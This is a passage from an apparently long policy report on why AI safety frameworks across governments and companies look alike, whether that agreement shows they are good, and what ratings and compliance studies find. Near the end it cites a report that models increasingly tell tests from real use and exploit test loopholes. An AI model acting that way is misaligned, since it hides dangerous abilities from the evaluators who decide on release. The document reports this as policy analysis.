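The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the firms were based in the EU. If 80% of the sample were based elsewhere and 300 firms cited the Act, then 141 of 2,378 outside firms (6%) and 159 of 595 EU firms (27%) did so. A Japanese firm that sells in Europe also has to comply with the Act there. The Brussels effect begins only when the firm applies the same rules to customers in Japan, and a mention in a company report doesn't show that it does.

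CSIS rejects the Brussels effect as the explanation for the frontier rules. It argues that Biden's order was the first influential text in that area and that the EU was still negotiating its own frontier chapter at the time. The argument is sound for the compute threshold, but it applies much less to high-risk uses such as hiring and medical software, for which the Commission had already proposed rules in April 2021.

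CSIS and Siegmann and Anderljung are therefore mostly explaining different parts of AI law, and both accounts may be right. Korea's decree offers some evidence for each. It follows the American compute figure, but it also exempts national defence and security, and the ministry notes that the EU's Act does the same. Korea can't be classed simply as influenced by Brussels or not.

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected the EU to have little effect on American law. The states' rules bear this out, although lawmakers in California, Massachusetts and Maine had earlier cited EU legislation when they reformed their rules on chemicals.

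### Pressure from above

Coercion has played a smaller part, and in the United States it has mostly worked against frontier AI rules. CSIS describes a December 2025 federal order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined funding limits for states with "onerous" ones, but Illinois passed its law despite the order.

Competition is harder to assess because, like company lobbying, it would be expected to weaken the rules. New York's final RAISE Act moved closer to California's S.B. 53 and lost several duties. Legislators may have feared that developers would leave, but a developer that still sells to New Yorkers can't avoid the law simply by moving its offices. A single standard for both states would also have been cheaper for companies, which would have been a reason to copy California even if S.B. 53 had been stricter.

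### China as a partial test of independence

If governments chose similar structures only because Western officials and companies were in contact, Chinese frameworks should look different. China is not a member of the network of AI institutes, and its regulators deal mainly with Chinese developers. Still, Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the EU, because it had done so in other fields.

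A standards committee issued China's national AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework's stated purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's own diplomatic proposal from 2023. The first version separates risks in the technology itself from risks in its use, and matches them with countermeasures. This follows the general logic of risk management, but the duties it recommends differ from the American ones, which are to publish a framework and a transparency report.

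A voluntary Chinese framework for frontier models is much closer to Western ones. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published it in 2025. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must prevent and "yellow lines" as early warnings, much as Western companies set capability thresholds. Its stages follow the usual risk management process, and it refers to both ISO 31000 and the Chinese national standard that adopts ISO 31000.

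This second framework is not independent of NIST's, since it cites the same source. But it does show that the likeness did not require American pressure or access to the European market, because the steps reached Chinese researchers through an international standard that China had already accepted for other industries.

### Deliberate alignment

Some of the similarity is deliberate, as the people who produced it have said. The mildest method is the crosswalk, which matches two sets of guidance so that a company that has followed one can see what it still has to do under the other. NIST has worked on a crosswalk between its framework and an ISO standard, and on others with Singapore and Japan.

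Officials write a crosswalk after both frameworks exist, so it cannot have caused the likeness it records. It may make the frameworks more alike later, if an agency revises its text to fill a gap that the crosswalk revealed. A crosswalk can also make two frameworks seem closer than they are. Its table may list "test the system" for both, even though one calls for a week of expert attacks and the other for a standard questionnaire.

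The G7, a group of large democracies, went further in 2023 with its Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The governments negotiated the text together, so their agreement on its contents was one joint decision, not seven independent ones. The code appeared on the same day as Biden's order, so neither could have copied the other's final version, but US officials helped write both.

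Two statements from late 2026 are more ambitious. In September, Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by leaders and ministers from about twenty countries, including Kenya, Singapore and Australia, and by the president of the European Commission. The call asks companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

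The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by the following day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Drezner's theory suggests that such a call will have limited effect unless at least the United States and China join, because most frontier developers are based there.

France, Japan, Britain and six other governments signed the Paris declaration of 9 November, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". The signatories will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and they want the network of AI institutes to help make results comparable.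 The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The declaration goes beyond existing laws on one point. Developers promise to have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. American state legislators had dropped a similar duty after S.B. 1047. The promise is voluntary and does not let any authority order a shutdown, which may be why companies could accept it.

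Neither statement can explain why the frameworks of 2023 to 2025 look alike, because both came too late. But they do affect how to interpret future agreement. Once governments commit to building on existing frameworks, the features that early drafters happened to choose will appear in more countries, and each new text will be weaker evidence that anyone re-examined them.

### A field with less convergence

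Public AI registers, where governments list the AI systems they use, are a helpful comparison. Many governments have created one, but no single template dominates. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and compared which of 23 kinds of information each register has a field for.

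Every register records the name of the system and the organisation responsible. Fifteen record the type of technology, and 14 include a description. Only two have a field for risks, two for the legal basis and two for outside evaluation, and only the American inventory has one for appeals. A list of systems would be useless without their names, so the common core could easily have arisen without copying. The registers mostly differ on the rarer items, which involve real choices.

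Das and Guha measured how similar each pair of registers was using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items found in both registers by the number found in at least one. If one register has fields for name, owner and purpose, and another has fields for name, owner and risk, they share two of four fields, so the index is 0.5. Across 120 pairs, the index ranged from 0.21 to 0.85 and averaged 0.53. Chile and Colombia had the highest figure, which suggests regional borrowing, but Mexico's register was almost as similar to a European one.

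The index depends on how many fields each register includes. The American inventory has 21 of the fields and Argentina's has five. Even if the American inventory contained all five, the index would be only 5/21, or 0.24. A low figure can therefore result from one government writing a longer form, even if both governments agree on what belongs on a short one.

Das and Guha looked for diffusion by testing whether registers created close together in time were more alike. Pairs created within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for other pairs. Das and Guha then shuffled the dates at random many times, and 18.4% of the shuffles produced a difference at least that large, so chance could easily explain it. They conclude that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing. To identify a mechanism, they would want evidence such as a borrowed template, technical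 assistance, shared professional networks or an account of how officials designed the register.

Das and Guha's test would miss some kinds of copying. If a government adopted a five-year-old template word for word, the test would count the two documents as far apart in time, and the match would weaken the result. The test also can't detect borrowing that affects only one or two fields. Still, their caution is justified, and many claims about frontier rules rest on less evidence. Korea's decree and the American states' shared figures are exceptions because they leave the kind of trace that Das and Guha did not find.

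Register designers deal mainly with their own agencies, while governments writing frontier rules deal with a common group of powerful companies asking for consistency. A few experts also advise several of these governments. These contacts may help explain why frontier rules are more alike than registers, but the two fields differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a clean test.

### How much older practice explains

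A shared source best explains the generic steps, since the NIST and Shanghai frameworks both cite ISO 31000. Independent reasoning could have produced a similar sequence, but that explanation is unnecessary for frameworks that cite the same standard.

Older practice explains the specific choices far less well. ISO 31000 has no compute threshold or revenue test and does not require companies to publish their risk plans. The threshold came from the 2023 order, the revenue test came from California, and the duty to publish most closely matches what companies had already promised. These choices determine which developers have duties and what outsiders can see, so they probably matter more in practice than the order of the steps.

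A shared engineering tradition also can't explain why governments adopted some of its practices and left out others. A lack of data partly explains why they left out numerical risk limits, but not why they left out outside evaluations. Qualified testers exist, and New York dropped its requirement for outside evaluations after fierce opposition. The influence of companies explains this omission better than engineering tradition or technical difficulty does.

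Governments acted at around the same time because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made general-purpose AI an urgent subject for many of them at once. They would probably have written some rules in the next few years even without watching one another, but they took ready-made ideas about what those rules should contain from one another and from the companies they consulted.

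## Is agreement among frameworks evidence that they are good?

When many governments require much the same things of AI developers, their agreement can be strong evidence that the requirements are good if each government reached its conclusions independently. If nine doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, it is probably correct. But if eight of them only read the first doctor's notes, their agreement adds very little. Governments that wrote AI frameworks drew on many of the same companies, experts and earlier texts, so how strong this evidence is depends on how closely they followed those sources and how carefully they checked them.

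### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that his theorem assumes every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the votes are independent, so one voter's success doesn't change the odds of another's. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

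Suppose nine officials separately judge whether a rule will reduce harm, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right 73% of the time. With 99 officials, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if each official has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of nine will be right 27% of the time, which is less often than a single official.

Governments may not meet the first assumption. Legislators often choose a bill because it can pass, and a different bill might reduce harm more. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether a test detects a dangerous capability is such a question, but how much risk the public should accept depends partly on people's values.

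Independence is also hard to achieve. Jurors who vote by secret ballot can't copy one another's votes, but they have all heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar will mislead many of them at once. Shared concepts and methods have a similar effect. Two ministries that never speak to each other can make the same mistake because both relied on the same report.

Jurors who share the same evidence may well judge it independently, as the theorem requires. But if the evidence is misleading enough, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Similarly, if an influential early report misjudged a risk from AI, having more governments read it would not correct the error.

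The philosopher William Wimsatt made a related argument about science in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He calls a result robust if several at least partly independent methods lead to it. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being faulty, all three will be faulty only once in 1,000 cases. But if they all depend on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, they will all fail once in ten cases. Wimsatt calls the apparent support in such cases illusory.

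According to *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, evidence can come from different materials, assumptions or theories and still lack the independence that the argument from agreement requires. The EU's AI Act and California's S.B. 53 have different legal forms and mostly different authors, but this doesn't make them independent sources of evidence.

### How nine frameworks can count as one

Statisticians can estimate how many independent sources a group of related ones is worth. Suppose that n sources estimate the same quantity, and the errors of each have a variance of v. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance of v/n. If the average correlation between the errors is r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A group of independent sources would be equally precise if their number were:

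n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine frameworks with r = 0.8, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.8) = 9 / 7.4, or about 1.2. The table also shows the result for 95 sources, the number of national AI strategies at the end of 2025.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Nine sources count as | 95 sources count as | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 95 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
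| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper limit is 1/r (*The Phases of Hierarchy*, 2026). *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) also found that the limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

The correlations in the table are illustrative. Measuring r for AI frameworks would be difficult because r describes how much their errors coincide, not how similar their texts are. Two frameworks may contain the same rule because both are right, so a researcher needs to know the correct answers to separate shared errors from shared successes.

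In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) checked a different kind of judge, language models, against an answer key. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each question. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by a formula Kohli credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

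However, a panel can be useful even if its members make similar mistakes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 AI judges counted as only about 2.6 independent ones, but together they did better than any one of them alone. Errors were more closely correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another from a family already on the panel. By analogy, a framework from a government that did its own research should add more evidence than another state bill based on S.B. 53.

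*The Phases of Hierarchy* also cautions that the effective number does not determine how much a majority gains. Suppose nine officials, each with a 60% chance of being right, all copy one colleague 80% of the time and judge independently the other 20%. The correlation is 0.8, and the majority is right 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 73% = 63% of the time. With a huge number of officials, the figure would approach 68%, because the majority would almost always be right when they judged independently. If they always judged independently, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, it would approach 100%.

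### What each adoption adds

Bayes' rule gives another way to calculate how strongly agreement supports a framework. Suppose a government would adopt a good framework 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. Each independent adoption then multiplies the odds that the framework is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Nine such adoptions multiply the odds by 1.5⁹, or about 38. Someone who started with even odds should now be 97% confident that the framework is good.

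If the first government judged the framework and the other eight would have copied it whether it was good or bad, the eight copies add no evidence. The odds that the framework is good rise by a factor of only 1.5, which raises confidence from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that how governments decide can matter more than how many agree.

Most governments probably do something between judging independently and copying blindly. Suppose the eight later governments check the framework a little, so that each would adopt a good one 90% of the time and a bad one 75% of the time. Each adoption then multiplies the odds that the framework is good by 1.2. The eight adoptions and the first government's decision together multiply the odds by about 6.5, which raises confidence to 87%. That figure is too high if all eight relied on the same adviser, because their checks would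 share the adviser's mistakes.

Lehtinen (2024) draws a similar distinction for scientific models in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*. Agreement among models can increase confidence in a result somewhat even if the models aren't fully independent, but high confidence requires evidence that their false assumptions are independent.

A list of adopters also leaves out the governments that considered a framework and rejected it. If nine governments independently adopt a framework and six reject it, the rejections cancel out six of the adoptions. The odds that the framework is good then rise by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and confidence reaches 77% instead of the 97% given by the nine adoptions alone.

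### Adopting the form without the function

The calculations so far assume that governments adopt a framework because they think it works. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt structures because others consider them proper. Doing so earns the organisations legitimacy and support, though their daily work may change little. DiMaggio and Powell built on this idea to explain why organisations in the same field become alike.

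Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, apply the idea to governments in developing countries. They use "isomorphic mimicry" to mean adopting the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without their function. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission's showcase projects were a modern jail and a courthouse that cost millions of dollars. Courts used the new courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

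Mozambique's budget system is a less extreme example. By donors' criteria, it was better than that of any other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But its average grade was a B for laws and procedures and a C for putting them into practice. Officials complained that the new system required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

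In *Looking like a state*, a 2017 book chapter, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe a situation in which "looks like" substitutes for "does". They argue that donors encourage mimicry when they reward governments for adopting "best practice", regardless of the results.

AI policy offers similar rewards. A government can get credit in a readiness index for having a strategy before the strategy has changed anything. A law can require developers to send risk assessments to a ministry where nobody has the expertise to judge them. An outsider reading only the text could not tell that law from one in a country with a well-staffed regulator.

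Pritchett and colleagues chose cases they knew well, so these cases show that mimicry happens but not how common it is. The mimicry argument is also more plausible for a government that writes its first AI strategy with outside help than for the EU or California, which wrote much of what others have copied.

### Risk matrices

Risk matrices are a good test of whether wide adoption shows that a method works. A risk matrix is a grid with an event's likelihood on one axis and its severity on the other. An assessor chooses a category on each axis, and the cell where the two categories meet gives a rating, such as low, medium or high.

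*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that organisations use these grids for terrorism, road building, climate change and many other risks. National and international standards encouraged their spread. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency has applied them to AI. Its *Risk assessment for use of AI* has a five-by-five grid, and its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) also has officials combine likelihood and consequence in a matrix.

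But Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) reports the same problem in oil and gas. ISO, the American Petroleum Institute and Norway's petroleum standards all recommend matrices, yet the engineers Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

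In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) rejects the claim that tools as widely accepted as risk matrices "cannot be wrong", using an example from Cox. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but the first is rated medium because each leak is tiny, and the second is rated high. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second.

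A matrix can even get every comparison between two categories wrong. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's simplest case, a two-by-two grid. A risk is "high" if both probability and severity are high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. Suppose also that probability and severity always add up to 0.75, so more severe events are less likely.

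| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating in the matrix | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.20 | medium | 0.110 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.30 | low | 0.135 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.40 | low | 0.140 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.60 | medium | 0.090 |

Both "low" risks are larger than all three "medium" ones. Someone choosing between a low and a medium risk by coin toss would pick the larger one half the time, but someone following this matrix never would. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. As in this example, the most serious events are often rare, partly because people work hardest to prevent them.

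More rows and columns make a risk matrix more precise, but they can't stop it from sometimes giving equal risks different ratings. On a graph of probability against severity, risks of equal size lie on a curve. For instance, 0.2 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.3 both equal 0.12. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so their edges can't follow the curve.

Cox therefore worked out what a matrix would need to do at a minimum. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his three conditions:

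- Every risk with the top rating is larger than every risk with the bottom rating.
- A risk that grows in both probability and severity passes through a middle rating on its way from bottom to top.
- Equal risks get the same rating, at least at the top and bottom of the scale.

Under these conditions, every cell in the left column and bottom row must have the lowest rating, and no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom can have the highest. A three-by-three grid therefore has only one possible pattern, in which only the top-right cell has the highest rating.

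The Australian grid for AI breaks these rules. It rates four cells in the left column and bottom row as medium, including "almost certain" harms with insignificant consequences and "rare" harms with severe ones. It also rates "unlikely" but severe harms, in the second row from the bottom, as high.

Some of this may be deliberate. Cox's theorem assumes that the size of a risk is its probability times its severity and that both scales start at zero. A government might reasonably want officials to give rare disasters more attention than multiplying the two would justify. But that would not explain why likely but insignificant harms get a medium rating.

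Vatanpour and colleagues offer a partial defence of matrices. They tested Cox's concern with Canadian data on twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, where frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The matrix put the real infections in the right order by category. It rated larger risks below smaller ones only after the researchers added four hypothetical infections based on the pattern in the data. They recommend keeping matrices but using them only to inform decisions. The ratings were also coarse, since the largest risk rated "low" was 1,000 times the smallest risk with that rating.

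The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to deal with first. This use is easier to defend than relying on a matrix to rank similar risks. A matrix can also help a group discuss its assumptions when it has little data. Krisper prefers that assessors estimate ranges of values and calculate the risk from them, which keeps the uncertainty visible but takes more work.

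The example of matrices shows that a method can spread across many industries, with the support of leading standards bodies, without good evidence that it improves decisions. AI frameworks have spread in a similar way and have had far less time to show results. The example doesn't show that popular methods usually fail, however, because critics have concentrated on a method with known flaws.

### When copying makes sense

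A government that copies a rule can still benefit from evidence others have collected. Pritchett and colleagues accept that copying is sensible where a problem has a universal technical solution, such as a cheap and effective vaccine. The case for using a vaccine depends on its clinical trials, not on how many other countries have bought it. The equivalent for an AI framework would be a record of reducing harm. Parts of AI frameworks come from industries that have such a record, but that record applies to AI only as far as the systems are similar and governments have copied the parts that reduced harm.

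Governments can also reject rules that fail elsewhere. If they do, the rules that remain are likely to be better than average, even if nobody designed them independently. The first frontier AI rules were written too early for governments to select them this way. A law passed in 2030, after several years of incident reports, could be better evidence that its rules are good than an identical law passed in 2025.

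Some agreement is useful even if a better option exists. Shared test methods, for example, let institutes compare scores. If developers report incidents to every government on the same form, regulators can combine the reports and notice patterns that would not be visible in one country's reports alone. This is a reason to have a common form, but not evidence that the current one includes the right questions.

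### Shared blind spots

The main danger of a common framework is that everyone who uses it can miss the same thing. Suppose three governments review a new model with the same checklist, and a serious hazard isn't on it. All three will miss the hazard, and the second and third reviews will only make people more confident that the model is safe.

Wimsatt describes a case from the 1960s and 1970s, when biologists built mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others. Almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Their agreement looked convincing because the models came from different biologists, some of them sympathetic to the idea, and differed in most of their simplifying assumptions.

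Michael Wade then tested group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could be strong enough to overwhelm selection among individuals. When he went back to twelve of the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared. Each model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One was, in effect, that groups differed in how long they survived but not in how fast they reproduced. All five assumptions made group selection look weaker.

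Wimsatt blames the biologists' shared research habits rather than simple copying. One such habit was treating a group as nothing more than a collection of individuals. People who write AI frameworks may likewise overlook the same risks if they have similar training, even when they work separately. For example, experts used to testing one model at a time might all pay too little attention to harms that arise when many AI agents interact.

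The comparison with biology is weak in some respects. Wade could test the models' prediction in a laboratory, while AI frameworks are meant to reduce harms that may be rare or take years to appear, so a shared error in them is probably harder to find. But the models all addressed one narrow question, whereas AI frameworks still differ in which risks and developers they cover, so one may cover a risk or developer that another omits. Governments would lose this backup if they harmonised their frameworks completely.

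## What do direct tests of quality find?

Frameworks that agree can share the same mistake, so comparing them with each other is not enough to judge their quality. Researchers have often scored AI frameworks against an outside standard, less often checked whether companies keep their promises, and hardly begun to measure whether the frameworks reduce harm.

### Twelve company frameworks and 65 criteria

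The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework does not mention it, to 100%, if nothing could be improved. A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a vague one such as "we may consider". On outside audits, for example, the Emirati company G42 got 90% for committing to one every year. Anthropic got 75% because its outside reviewers check whether it followed its procedures but not whether the procedures worked. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning that it might involve outside experts.

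The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally towards the total.

| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | ways to find known and unknown risks, and models of how they cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | a risk tolerance, with measurable signs of danger and targets for safeguards | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
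| Risk treatment | security, safeguards against misuse, checks that both work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | who decides, who checks them, what the company publishes | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. The last column describes an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion. Just by copying existing practices, it would score three times the median, but still only 54%.

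The totals would be low under any weighting of SaferAI's four dimensions, because no company scored above 49% in any of them. The ranking is more sensitive to the weights. If governance were left out, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%, reversing the top two, and G42 would drop from third to fifth.

### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with careful engineers and a short framework can score badly, while one that promises a lot and does little can score well. They also checked whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is good. A company can therefore get a high score for publishing clear capability thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would pass.

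The criteria assume that practices that work in aviation and nuclear power would also work for AI, which is doubtful for some of them. A company might leave out a numerical risk tolerance because it is careless or because nobody knows how to calculate one for a general-purpose model, and it would get the same low score either way.

The scores for combined best practices help separate these explanations. In governance, the combined score is 75% and the median is 20%, so most companies have left out things that at least one competitor has already promised. Other industries have also long used boards and internal auditors. In risk analysis, even the combined score is only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted the governance practices available to them, while in risk analysis the methods may not exist yet. A low score is therefore a stronger criticism in governance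 than in risk analysis.

But one company's promise doesn't prove that another could keep it. Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities got the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. A company with weaker models can more easily promise strict measures, because it may never have to apply them.

SaferAI is also not a neutral judge of its own standard. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both the proposal and the ratings based on it. SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, as the paper discloses, and then ranked it third. The scoring is at least easy to check, since Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

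### What the frameworks leave out together

The ratings show one blind spot that the companies share. Most watch for two to four kinds of danger, usually chosen from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but hardly any say how they would discover a danger that is not on their list. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on identifying unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%.

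OpenAI did include a team to look for new categories of risk in an early version of its framework, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. It later dropped that provision, which made the frameworks more alike on this point but removed something useful.

Independent oversight is another common gap. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

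CSIS reaches a similar judgement about the measures that laws and voluntary codes share, which it sees as the minimum that participants could agree on. A minimum can still be useful, but CSIS cites the low ratings that SaferAI and others have given the companies, and concludes that the measures would not be enough in the long run even if they were compulsory.

### Newer ratings and weaker promises

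The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on more than their frameworks. Seven outside experts graded evidence on 37 indicators, including model tests, whistleblower protections and known incidents. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

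For the part on safety frameworks, the index uses SaferAI's four dimensions and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, but the experts did the grading. They gave Anthropic a B−, which sounds much better than 34%. Anthropic had revised its framework between the two ratings, but a panel's letter grade and an average of 65 strict criteria would probably differ even for the same text. The two ratings are not fully independent, because they share a structure and much of their evidence.

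The index also shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all leading developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

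The argument has some force. If a company would never have kept its promise to pause, the public loses little when the company withdraws it, and gains a more honest account of what to expect. But a pause that depends on competitors is least likely to happen when competition is fiercest, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to take risks. If every company waits for the others, the frameworks will be alike and none will lead to a pause.

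Anthropic explained its decision at length, but xAI did less to justify its changes in August 2025, when it replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise that outside experts would test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores, but without an explanation they could not tell whether xAI made the changes because it had learned something or just because it wanted more leeway.

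Anthropic has also reviewed what its framework achieved. It reports that its stricter safeguards, in use since May 2025, proved feasible, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. It also says the principles behind such frameworks helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU's Code. This is good evidence that the framework could be put into practice and that it spread, but it doesn't show that the framework prevented harm.

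### Do companies keep their promises?

The eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 were the earliest large set of promises to a government, and they are the best studied. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. They then searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence.

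The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some signatories barely develop models, so the commitment on weights hardly applied to them. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The true rate of compliance could be higher than 53%, or lower if companies described their work too generously.

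The study also can't show what the commitments changed. The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and some of them may have tested their models the same way without any promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

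Evidence on the Seoul commitments of 2024 is patchier. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had promised a framework there but had not published one. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. CSIS cites a tracker by Project Midas that gave Anthropic a B− for keeping the commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse.

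xAI shows why a compliance rate can mislead. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although its framework promised to share such results. That is a fairly clear failure. But the draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final version, published a month later, had no such thresholds. A researcher checking Grok 4 against the draft would have found that it had crossed a line, while one using the final version would find no line to cross. Companies can improve their compliance rate by promising less, so a rate means little unless the promises are rated too.

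### Do better frameworks go with less harm?

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. CSIS cites the report's warnings that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards and that it remains uncertain how well many protections work in practice.

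The report also notes that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability before release. The developer could then follow any framework built on capability thresholds exactly and still release a model that the framework was supposed to stop.

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison between frameworks and results, because it grades current harms in a separate category. That category covers safety benchmark scores, privacy, serious incidents and military use, among other things.

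| Company | Published framework? | Grade for framework | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | yes | C | C |
| Meta | yes | C− | D− |
| xAI | yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | no | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | D− | C− |
| DeepSeek | no | F | D− |
| Mistral | no | F | F |

Converting the letter grades to numbers gives a correlation of 0.70 between the two columns, so companies with better frameworks tend to do better on current harms. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published frameworks, got better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which have.

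The correlation is weak evidence that frameworks work. It covers only nine companies, and an expert who graded both categories may have been kinder to a company that had already made a good impression. A company that cares about safety may also write a better framework and build safer products without one causing the other. The institute also warns that the category relies heavily on benchmarks and probably understates real harm.

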